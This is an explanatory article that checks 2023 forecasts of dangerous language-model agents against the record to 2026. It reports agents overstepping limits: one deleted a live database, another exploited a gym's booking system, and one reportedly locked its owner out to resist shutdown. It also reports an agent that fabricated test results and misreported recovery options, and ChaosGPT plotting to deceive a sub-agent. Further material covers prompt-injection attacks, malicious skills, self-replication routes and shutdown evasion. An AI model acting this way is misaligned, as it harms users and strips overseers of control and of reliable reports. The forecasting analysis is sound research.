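# 2023 forecasts of when language model agents would become dangerous, checked against the record to 2026

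## Language model agents in 2023 and how to score forecasts about them

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model itself only turns text into more text, so it needs surrounding software, called a scaffold, to prompt it, execute the actions it picks and return the results. Researchers had built such agents before, but two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, made them widely known in the spring of 2023, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. People soon began to predict when agents would gather money and computers, copy themselves or do serious damage, and some gave probabilities or dates. By December 2026, many of those predictions can be checked. The results depend heavily on what each forecaster meant by danger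 and on the scoring method.

### How a scaffold makes an agent

An ordinary chatbot waits for a person after every answer. With AutoGPT, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained, the user supplies only a high-level goal, and the model writes a plan and works through it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, give the clearest account of the loop that makes this possible:

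1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal ("Set up a Bitcoin wallet", for example) and the types of action available.
2. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next, then the action it has picked.
3. The scaffold parses that text and executes the action. It might run a line of code, open a web page, or hand a subtask to a second agent that starts with a fresh prompt.
4. The scaffold appends the action and its result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model.

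The loop then repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or somebody stops it. The model itself does not change during the task. Its memory of the task is the growing text and any files it has saved, and it can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the text got too long, the simplest scaffold that Kinniment and colleagues built dropped the earliest actions.

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small software company in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*. A survey of agents by Weng (2023) reprints the instructions that the program sent to the model. The user fills in a name, a description and a few goals. The program adds fixed instructions to decide everything without asking the user for help, to pursue simple strategies "with no legal complications", and to save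 important information quickly, because the model's short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words. It then lists 20 commands, which include searching Google, reading and writing files, running Python code, starting further agents, sending a tweet, doing nothing and shutting down. The model must reply in a fixed format, with fields for reasoning, a plan, self-criticism and one command. AutoGPT could act in the world only through these commands, but running Python code let it do a good deal more than the list suggests.

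Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle who had been trying to automate the work of a startup founder, created BabyAGI and posted its code on 2 April 2023. The script was about 140 lines long and worked from a to-do list instead of a menu. One call to the model did the first task on the list, and the script stored the result in a database. A second call wrote new tasks based on that result, and a third reordered the list by priority. Kahn noted that the original version did not execute its responses. Given the task of emailing a customer, it would have written the email but not sent it. Other developers soon added the missing tools.

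Neither program worked well. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried both that April and could not find "a single practical use case" where they did a good job, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, called AutoGPT harmless "for now". Weng attributed the problems to the models' limited text window, their difficulty changing plans after unexpected errors, and replies that broke the required format (much of AutoGPT's code was for parsing replies).

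Faults like these compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. Real agents sometimes recover, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a modest gain in reliability could make a clumsy program able to complete long tasks, which helps to explain why sensible people looking at the same programs in 2023 could disagree so much about how soon agents would matter.

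### ChaosGPT

Within a week of AutoGPT's release, someone told a copy of it to destroy humanity. This copy, ChaosGPT, appeared in a YouTube video that The Quint dates to 5 April 2023. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it was a modified AutoGPT running on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, and could browse the web, read and save files, talk to other agents and execute code. Its user described it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user also switched on AutoGPT's continuous mode, which runs without asking for approval at each step. The screen displayed a warning that this mode might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

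ChaosGPT then mostly searched the web, according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023). It searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It started a second agent to research weapons, and when that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT produced a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming. The plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. When Vice wrote, its only effect on the world was two tweets to an account with 19 followers. The Decoder also noticed that ChaosGPT's plan was to manipulate people only within the law, probably because of the stock instruction about legal complications, which apparently nobody had removed.

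Many people treated ChaosGPT as a joke. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, agreed that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate a dangerous weapon. But the group argued that if someone one day builds an AI that can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for that harm. ChaosGPT is decent evidence that someone would ask, since someone did within days. It is weaker evidence about when agents would be able to cause such harm, because it shows only that an agent built on GPT-3.5 in April 2023 was nowhere close.

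### What "dangerous" meant

Forecasters in 2023 used "dangerous" to mean at least three things. Some meant that agents would acquire resources, by earning or stealing money and buying computing power with it. Others meant that agents would replicate, by setting up working copies of themselves on new machines. Others meant that agents would cause serious harm, such as deaths or large financial losses.

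Acquiring resources, replicating and causing harm can each happen without the others. An agent that runs an honest online shop acquires resources without hurting anyone, and one that wipes a hospital's records does grave harm without making money or copying itself. Much tamer behavior can also be mistaken for replication. AutoGPT's command for starting another agent looked like self-copying, but the new agent was another series of requests to OpenAI's servers, billed to the same user, and it would stop when the company or the user closed the account.

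A forecast of harm can't be scored without a threshold for what counts as harm. Kahn's article mentions fraud, cyberattacks, misinformation and purchases that the user never intended, but the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an accidental large bill from OpenAI. If such bills count, a forecast of "harm from agents" came true at once, but a forecast that requires a mass-casualty event has to be scored separately.

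The most careful definition from that year covers resources and replication together. Kinniment and colleagues worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and now goes by the name METR. They called the combined ability autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

- bring in money, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online;
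- turn that money, or anything else of value it holds, into extra computing power;
- set up its weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the model) and its scaffold on fresh machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

Under this definition, a system can be capable of ARA without being able to steal its own weights from the company that made it. Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk after the weights had leaked or been stolen. They cared about replication because it makes the usual way of estimating risk unreliable. Testers can form some idea of what one agent might do in an afternoon, but it is far harder to predict what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running time, when they can spend money to make more copies and when even crude methods such as blackmail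 or ransomware could have a large total effect.

ARA is an ability, so a forecast that agents will have it is a capability forecast, which predicts what agents will be able to do, whether or not they ever do it outside a test. An event forecast predicts that something will happen. ARC Evals' tests measured capability, and the testers edited out the models' refusals so that the results would reflect ability rather than inclination. Agents can have an ability long before they use it, if they ever do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small unsanctioned operation, but that does not establish that one had occurred. The same facts could therefore make a 2023 forecast of the ability right and a 2023 forecast of the event wrong.

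Harm from an agent can be misuse, where a person directs the agent to do damage, or autonomous harm, where the agent does damage that nobody asked for. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, but any damage it had done would have been misuse, despite its statements about dominance, because its user had typed in the goals. An agent that buys things its owner never meant to buy is a small case of autonomous harm. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when an agent given a criminal goal goes well beyond what the person had in mind, or an agent given an innocent goal breaks into something to achieve it. A forecast that doesn't say which kind of harm it covers leaves room for argument afterwards. Forecasting sites try to prevent this by publishing resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a question has come true.

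### Scoring a forecast

Meteorologists had this problem long before anyone had AI agents. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that people had been arguing over how to verify weather forecasts for more than half a century, in part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. The measure that now bears Brier's name is the usual choice for a yes-or-no question. Write *p* for the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is then

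(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Take an invented forecast of 20%. If the event fails to happen, the score is 0.2² = 0.04. If it happens, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to say what they believe. If the forecast is *p* and the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 20%, a forecaster who says 20% has an expected score of 0.16, one who plays the danger down to 5% has about 0.18, and one who inflates it to 50% has 0.25.

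A single score proves little. Events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, so a forecaster who said 20% and scored 0.64 when the event happened may still have judged the probability correctly. Scores are more informative when several people answered the same question. If the event happened, a forecaster who said 5% would score 0.90, clearly worse than the 0.64 for a forecaster who said 20%.

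A full date forecast spreads probability over time, so it is scored differently, by where in that spread the event fell. Suppose that in May 2023 a forecaster gave a 25% chance of some event by May 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2033. If the event came in May 2025, it fell at the 25th percentile, which is early but not a bad miss. The forecaster's median implied a wait of four years, and the actual wait was two. The forecast was therefore an underestimate, meaning that it put danger later, or gave it a lower probability, than the record supports. An overestimate errs the other way. If the event had still not happened by December 2026, that would not count against the forecast, which gave slightly better than even odds of that outcome.

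There is a recent precedent for comparing the expected wait with the actual one. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the group's own scenario of rapid AI progress, published in April 2025, and found that measurable quantities were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something forecast to take a year takes about eighteen months. Such figures depend heavily on the grader's choices. When the group averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the pace rose to 75%, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. On one important measure, the length of coding task that AI can complete, progress was 1.04 times as fast as the group's forecasting model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in its published graph, which contained an error. It is probably fairest to score what the forecaster published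 at the time and mention the error.

Some of the best-known statements of 2023 include neither a probability nor a date. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their tests were "not adequate to rule out" that near-future agents would be capable of ARA. This statement can't be given a Brier score, and the absence of runaway agents a year or two later does not refute it. We can still judge whether the caution was warranted by looking at how much uncertainty the evidence left at the time and how close later agents came to ARA.

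Finally, a question stays open until its deadline unless the event happens first. "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time before 2030, but it can resolve as no only once 2030 arrives. Someone who checks such long-range questions in 2026 and counts only the settled ones will therefore find only yeses, and could wrongly conclude that forecasters had underestimated how likely these events were. The open questions have to be reported too, with a note of how much time has passed.

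### The forecasts that survive

Even perfect scoring cannot correct for a biased sample of forecasts. People remember the forecasts that were alarming or that turned out to be strikingly right or wrong. Most people who thought in April 2023 that agents would do little for the next three years never wrote that down.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons why published predictions of human-level AI would skew early. People tend to state views that they think others do not share. Those who expect a momentous change soon are more worried about it, so they talk about it more, and publishers like worrying claims. Record-keeping can also favor early dates. One collection of forecasts included Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 but left out Mitch Kapor's bet that none would. AI Impacts estimated very roughly that the combined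 effect on median dates is less than a decade. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that people working on human-level AI gave dates around two decades earlier than others in the same collection.

None of this work concerned agents or the harm they might do, but the same reasons apply, and the one about worry should apply especially to forecasts of danger. Surveys are less affected, since people with dull opinions answer them too. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and checked whether those who replied differed from those who did not. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets fall in between, because they record low probabilities along with high ones, but only on questions that somebody found interesting enough to ask. A handful of 2023 forecasts that people still discuss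 in 2026 can therefore support a verdict on each forecaster, but not on whether the field as a whole was too alarmed or too calm.

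## Zvi Mowshowitz's predictions about AutoGPT, April 2023

About two weeks after AutoGPT appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz ended *On AutoGPT* with roughly two dozen predictions about agents like it. Mowshowitz worries that advanced AI could kill everyone, so he had no wish to play down the danger, but he hedged heavily, writing that he was "thinking-out-loud" and expected to change his mind about a lot of it by the end of May. He mostly left out dates and gave no probabilities, so the predictions can't be given Brier scores.

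Overall, he was better at predicting what would go wrong than when. His main predictions about danger came out as follows, with one about games added because it is among the few with a date:

| Prediction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Agents stay severely limited in the short term, with no string of major incidents or accomplishments | Right |
| Economic impact starts with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year | Roughly right about the model, too early on the date |
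| Popular game worlds full of agents within a year | Wrong |
| Hidden instructions in web pages and emails are a major problem for agents | Right |
| At least one unfit system comes into wide use | Right, in early 2026 |
| Larger and larger sums of money go up in smoke | Too vague to score |
| Agents are loose on the internet, with no way to shut them down, by the end of 2023 | Wrong, much too early |
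| GPT-5 versions are much sturdier and a lot scarier | Right about sturdier; "scarier" has no scale |
| Testers find abilities once thought disqualifying, and release goes ahead | Right in outline, hard to score |

### The slow years

Mowshowitz never defined "the short term", but his prediction for it holds on any sensible reading. The question *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?* was posted on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. As late as 2024, the user who posed it wrote that AutoGPT and BabyAGI strayed from their tasks and got stuck in loops, so most people preferred to use the models directly. Mowshowitz had also expected the successful agents to be "less universal, less auto" for a while. That fits too, since the agents that made the most progress by late 2024 specialized in writing code.

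His guess about economic impact was less accurate. He thought it would start roughly when agents could use "GPT-4.5 or similar", or in about a year if that took a long time. That year ended in April 2024, and OpenAI did not release GPT-4.5 until February 2025. At the end of 2024, the Manifold user still saw little adoption outside coding. By early 2026 things had clearly changed. The investor Garry Tan's team reportedly used coding agents to deliver 600,000 lines of production code in two months, according to the United Nations University article *The Lobster in the Machine*. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, but nobody was getting comparable output from AutoGPT. If the economic impact began between the end of 2024 and early 2026, it took 20 to 34 months instead of 12, and agents advanced at between a third and three-fifths of the pace Mowshowitz expected.

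The GPT-4.5 guess looks better, because that model came out within the window. However, the Manifold user credited much of the improvement to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to think at length without getting stuck.

The Manifold question shows how hard it is to score a phrase like "mostly work". Its creator planned to try the agents personally and to consider whether people commonly used them for everyday productivity. A typical task was to summarize the state of an industry by searching the web, reading pages, and searching again based on what turned up. Traders had earlier put the chance at 20%, and about 60 of them had it at 17% in late December 2024. The question asked about advances "this year", so it dates from 2024, after AutoGPT had already disappointed people, and it isn't evidence of what anyone expected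 in the spring of 2023.

With days to go, the creator was leaning towards resolving the question at 50% or 75% because of o1 and a similar Google model. Another trader did not count o1 as an agent, because it thinks for a while and then gives a single answer. This trader's team had also tried Devin, a well-known coding agent, and had not found it useful. A forecast of 17% scores 0.03 if the question resolves to no, 0.11 at 50%, 0.34 at 75%, and 0.69 if it resolves to yes, so the score depends mostly on the creator's subjective judgment.

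Two Manifold questions with stricter tests resolved no. For *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024) to resolve yes, its creator had to put on a blindfold and use voice commands to get an agent to resolve the question on the website within 30 minutes. *Will a consumer-grade autonomous AI be released by an established tech firm* required a self-directed product that consumers could use without much difficulty by the end of 2024.

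In games, Mowshowitz expected a popular and fun online world of agents within the year, many such worlds in 2024, and a boom in virtual reality as a result. The boom never came, and the first gathering of agents to attract wide public attention was a text forum that opened in January 2026.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agents on that forum mostly ran on OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under an earlier name. According to *Agents Unleashed* (2026), a newsletter article, it was meant to manage calendars, summarize emails and send reminders. OpenClaw uses much the same loop as AutoGPT, with a model such as Anthropic's Claude choosing the actions, but it keeps running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of these agents, describes how the software connects a model to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging apps, so an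 agent can start running by itself, retrieve information from earlier sessions and message people. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation, according to the software developer Willison (2026).

OpenClaw took off in late January 2026. By March it was the most popular software project on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, according to *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), an essay about the risks of such agents. UNU put its star count at 247,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest, not how many people ran the program. Neurohive's *OpenClaw the Lobster That Took Over the World* has better evidence of deployment. It says that the Chinese company Tencent launched a suite of products using OpenClaw on 10 March, and that the city of Shenzhen reportedly offered to refund 40% of companies' costs for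 using it, up to 2 million yuan a year.

Mowshowitz predicted that the incidents would probably include at least one system in wide use "when it really, really shouldn't have been". OpenClaw fits this description. He also named prompt injection, OpenClaw's main weakness, in which an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads. He wrote that anyone who gave an agent free access to the internet or to their email would have "a high probability of regretting it".

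According to ADM+S, an Australian research center, the researcher Matvey Kukuy showed how easy this was by emailing an OpenClaw agent a malicious prompt, which it acted on immediately. In a security test that Mowshowitz quoted in *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026), 91% of injection attacks succeeded and OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100. Users also extend their agents with "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts that strangers share online, and some of these were malicious. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that two of them stole information from Macs. The same month, *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described an agent falling for the kind of fraudulent message that fools people.

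At the height of the OpenClaw craze, Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, called it a disaster waiting to happen, and Willison picked this class of software as the most likely to cause AI's equivalent of the Challenger disaster. *Agents of Chaos* covers sixteen case studies from three weeks in February and classes eight as harmful. In November, Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, still considered it both very useful and a major security challenge. It is harder to tell whether most users came to regret using it, since security tests count successful attacks, not victims. Mowshowitz deserves more credit for naming the weakness almost three years ahead than for predicting that somebody would someday distribute something unfit, which was always likely to happen.

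He also predicted incidents of "ascending orders of magnitudes of money being lit on fire". Scoring this prediction would require a dated list of losses that agents caused, and he had added that the public would not always hear about them. The best-known loss around OpenClaw does not count because human scammers caused it. ADM+S reported that they launched a fake cryptocurrency in OpenClaw's name and made millions.

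Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had told an agent to build a social network for agents, with humans "welcome to observe", and the site soon claimed more than a million members. Agents founded a religion, wrote manifestos about the end of humanity and discussed a private language. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that an exposed database let outsiders post as any agent. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million claimed agents, or 88 per account.

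In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the activity was the agents' own. OpenClaw agents normally wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post steadily, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post erratically. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average, and treated ratios below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and ratios above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to measure, 27% looked autonomous, 37% looked human-driven, and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral episodes to the agents that started them. Three had erratic timing, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify.

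Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but three cases out of six are too few to support that. Erratic timing can have causes other than human involvement, and it correlated only weakly with Li's other signs of it. Still, none of the six stories clearly began with an agent acting alone. *Personality Self-Replicators* noted in March that Moltbook had lost nearly all its momentum, while OpenClaw was still growing.

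### Loose by the end of 2023

Mowshowitz's boldest prediction was that by the end of 2023 people would have "set loose" the first agents on the internet, with no way for humans to control them or shut them down.

The case for the prediction is weak. ChaosGPT had already run without anyone approving its steps. Someone could also have run an agent on LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked in March 2023, so that no AI company could cut it off. A few people probably did leave such programs running and forget about them. But whoever owned the machine or paid for the server could still shut the program down, and the agents of 2023 were too error-prone to move themselves anywhere else. No known agent of 2023 was loose in the sense Mowshowitz described. The prediction did come true almost at once if "loose" just means unattended, but then it isn't very interesting.

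Even the Moltbook agents were not loose in Mowshowitz's sense. After the security breach, the site went down for about 44 hours, and its operators reset every agent's login. According to Li, the agents could not return until their owners reconnected them by hand.

Mowshowitz's own later writing also counts against his prediction. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, published 25 months after his deadline, he discussed an OpenClaw agent whose owner had told it to save the environment. According to the campaigner Kat Woods, the agent spammed the forum with advice on saving water, locked its owner out when he tried to stop it, and ran for about four hours until a friend unplugged the small computer it was running on. The story may have been a hoax (Mowshowitz guessed it was a joke that got out of hand), but even in the story, unplugging one computer was enough to stop the agent. He warned that "we are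 not far from the point" where such a bot would copy itself to the cloud before anyone could unplug it.

Copying had at least become much easier, as *Personality Self-Replicators* explains. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes of text. To replicate, the agent has to rent a server, perhaps with its owner's login, install OpenClaw from the public code, copy the files across and start the program. It doesn't need to steal a large model's weights, which would take up about a terabyte, because the copy can keep sending requests to an AI company's servers. This is a much smaller feat than ARA as ARC Evals defined it. The hardest part is probably paying the bills. Free hosting exists, and agents have tried to earn money through gig work, prediction markets and launching crypto tokens, but many of these attempts fail.

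In March 2026 the essay still said to expect uncontrolled copies "before too long". Mowshowitz had predicted them in less than nine months, and after 35 months they had not appeared, so agents had progressed at no more than a quarter of the pace he predicted.

He added that people paying attention would realize there was no good way to shut down the next generation of agents if it went rogue. This prediction has held up better. A hosting company can close an agent's server, the model's provider can refuse its requests, and payment firms can block its payments, but an agent with an open-weight model, decentralized hosting and cryptocurrency might get around all three. In early 2026, Moltbunker's makers claimed to offer decentralized hosting that agents could use to replicate, though the project was probably a crypto scam.

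### GPT-5 and the testers

Mowshowitz predicted that GPT-5 versions of these agents would be "much more robust, and a lot scarier". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and agents of that generation can finish far longer tasks than AutoGPT could, so he was right about robustness. "Scarier" is a matter of opinion, but an incident in Australia may illustrate what he meant. *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) retells a report by the broadcaster ABC about Andrew, an AI company employee who asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's software that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the rules allowed. It then removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

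The damage was trivial, but the agent caused it autonomously while carrying out a mundane errand. Given the same request in April 2023, AutoGPT would most likely have got stuck in a loop. Misuse has also become easier. Kashif (2026) reported in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* that an amateur had used these agents to break into 14 companies.

Mowshowitz thought ARC's testers would most likely notice things that everyone involved would previously have called reasons not to release a model. The companies would then announce "safeguards", change their standards and release it anyway. Companies have since revised their safety thresholds and released stronger models with new safeguards, as he broadly predicted. But the charge that they would abandon their earlier standards is hard to check, because it depends on what people would have said beforehand and no leading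 AI company had published thresholds by April 2023.

### Herd and Constantin

Other people who wrote about AutoGPT that spring disagreed widely about timing. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd (2023) expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" within a year and found the prospect "absolutely bone-chilling". This had not happened by April 2024. Moltbook appeared 33 months after the post, and counting it as a fulfillment of the forecast would be generous because so few people were behind it.

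Herd later reviewed the post and gave two reasons for the slow progress. Models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than Herd had assumed, until companies trained them specifically for it. Agents also struggled with the messy code behind web pages until they could view the pages as images. Herd still thought agents built on language models were likely to be the first truly dangerous AI systems.

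A reader replied to Herd's original post with a more hopeful scenario but gave no date. An AutoGPT successor might hack into a supercomputer or trick some IT workers while pursuing another goal, and OpenAI would stop it by cutting off its access to the model. Governments would then be scared into taking the larger risk seriously. Andrew's gym booking resembled the start of this scenario on a much smaller scale, since the agent exploited somebody else's system to complete an innocent task. An OpenClaw agent that depends on Claude could also be stopped by cutting off its access, but that safeguard is lost if the agent uses an open-weight model.

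Mowshowitz thought that since people were clearly going to build agents, it was better for them to start with weak models, so that capable agents would arrive gradually and with some warning. By that reasoning, the long delay between AutoGPT and capable agents had a drawback, because models kept improving while few people had any experience of agents going wrong.

Participants in the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research program, wrote a short story in which a self-improving agent copies itself across the internet and ends up controlling most technical infrastructure. It offers less to check, because the writers gave no dates and said it was not a prediction. They acknowledged that early agents might disappoint and the hype might fade, which would make their plot implausible. Agents did largely disappoint, and the hype largely faded, over the next year or so.

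Sarah Constantin thought the danger was much further off. In *Why I am not an AI doomer* (2023), she accepted that a powerful AI pursuing its own goals would be an existential threat, and that people probably couldn't stop it. But she did not expect one in the 2020s, and "likely not in the 2030s". She thought such an AI would need a better model of the world than language models have, including an understanding of cause and effect, and would have to keep its goal when its way of representing the world changed. She pointed out that a chess program trained on one board notation generally can't play from another.

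Mowshowitz admired Constantin's essay but wasn't persuaded. He doubted that an AI could model the world well without learning about causes along the way. He expected that years of tinkering with scaffolds by "the whole internet" would get agents to a human level at holding on to goals. He also remarked that "not in the 2020s" was not much reassurance. His main objection was to Constantin's claim that the financial incentives to solve these problems were fairly weak. He was confident that this was wrong, because a real agent would be enormously valuable and everyone would know it.

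Mowshowitz was right that agents would attract money. In early 2026 OpenAI hired the creator of OpenClaw, shares in the Chinese AI company MiniMax rose 27% over the weekend after it adopted the software, and an entrepreneur who had paid $70 million for the address ai.com used it to advertise an easier version. But an agent that cheats a gym's booking system is far from the threat Constantin described in her forecast. Her first deadline is the end of 2029, and a little over half of the time had passed by December 2026.

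## The Metaculus forecast of the first serious harm, May 2023

Neither Mowshowitz nor Herd put a probability on serious harm, but a small group on Metaculus did. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. On 14 May 2023 it opened a question about the first report that an "agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT" had "been used to do significant real-world harm". ("Agentized LLM" was also Herd's term for a language model agent.) Forty-three people had answered by the time the question closed on 10 June. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) gives their combined forecast:

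- 25% by 30 November 2023
- 50% by 5 May 2024
- 75% by 13 January 2025
- 95.7% by 30 December 2026, which left 4.3% for anything later, including never

Counting from the day the question closed, the median implied a wait of 330 days, or about eleven months.

A companion question, Metaculus' *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm?* (2023), tied the date of first harm to whether an agent would improve itself by July 2023. Its median was 11 May 2024, six days later than the main question's, and forecasters gave only a 1.2% chance to dates after 2026. Both questions ran over the same four weeks, and many of the same people probably answered them, so the companion question adds little independent support.

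### What would count

"Used to do" most naturally means misuse, though on a looser reading it also covers harm that is a by-product of using an agent for ordinary work. The companion question's title, which includes "first cause harm", doesn't mention a user. "Reported" requires little proof, since a credible company's statement is a report even if no one can check it. "Like Auto-GPT" excludes a chatbot that writes a fraudulent email for a person to send.

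The forecast gives no numerical threshold for "significant." A reasonable minimum is a serious loss to people other than the agent's user, which is far below the 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage that some other forecasters considered.

A score based on the plain wording of the question's title is provisional, because a question's detailed criteria take precedence over its title and Metaculus could still resolve this one differently. In November 2025, more than two months after the strongest candidate became public, Metaculus still listed the question as waiting to be resolved, with resolution scheduled for 1 January 2027.

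### 2023 and 2024

ChaosGPT came before the question opened and hurt nobody. Nothing known from the rest of 2023 comes close to qualifying.

There is some direct evidence that no such harm occurred in 2024. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which covered attacks before 2025 in which a language model played an important part, resolved no. Its final forecast of 0.4% shows little foresight, since the deadline had almost arrived. The question set a higher bar than "significant harm" by requiring a "major" attack, but it did not require an agent, and still no attack met it.

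The earliest dated accident is from October 2024. Daily AI News' *What 10 Real AI Agent Disasters Taught Me About Autonomous Systems* lists an agent at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that left a desktop computer unable to start after changing its startup software. The agent did real damage that nobody had asked for, but only to one computer, which belonged to the people running the agent.

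More events of this size occurred in early 2025. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money without permission, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*. A threshold for significant harm low enough to include this loss would include almost any incident.

In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 public records about agents, classifies this as a demonstrated ability rather than a harm, because nobody documented a customer who had lost anything.

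### Replit, July 2025

The first accident to get wide attention came a month later. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

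The agent alone caused the deletion. It also produced fake data and test results, and it falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, which delayed the recovery. The software blogger Vanlightly noted that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. Much of the coverage quoted the agent "admitting" what it had done, but the agent was wrong about the rollback, so its account of its own actions is not reliable evidence.

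Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and most of the criticism was about how serious it had been. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback feature, and that Lemkin had apparently believed the agent instead. Fast Company, quoted in the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, said that it was "not a catastrophic software failure" and that users might overestimate what such agents can do.

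Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested why the Replit deletion happened by rebuilding the situation offline in two versions. In the first, the software's tests ran on the live site's database, as reports of the incident suggested, so an agent that ran them to check its work would wipe the live records. The second differed only in that the tests used a temporary database, so running them did no damage. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs without it. The experiment can't show what happened inside Replit's product, but it suggests that a careless agent and an ordinary hazard like a shared database are enough to explain the deletion.

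Replit fails the Metaculus question twice. Nobody used the agent to do harm, and the victim was its own user, who recovered the data.

### Extortion with Claude Code, August 2025

The first event that clearly fits the question became public on 27 August 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organizations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The campaign had potentially affected at least 17 organizations in the previous month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The stolen material included medical records, bank details and social security numbers. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though another part of the report mentions occasional higher demands.

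The criminal chose the goal, supplied a file of preferred methods, and falsely told the agent that the work was authorized security testing. Within those limits, Anthropic said, the agent made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take and how to word the threats. The agent also went through the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the newsletter OODA Loop.

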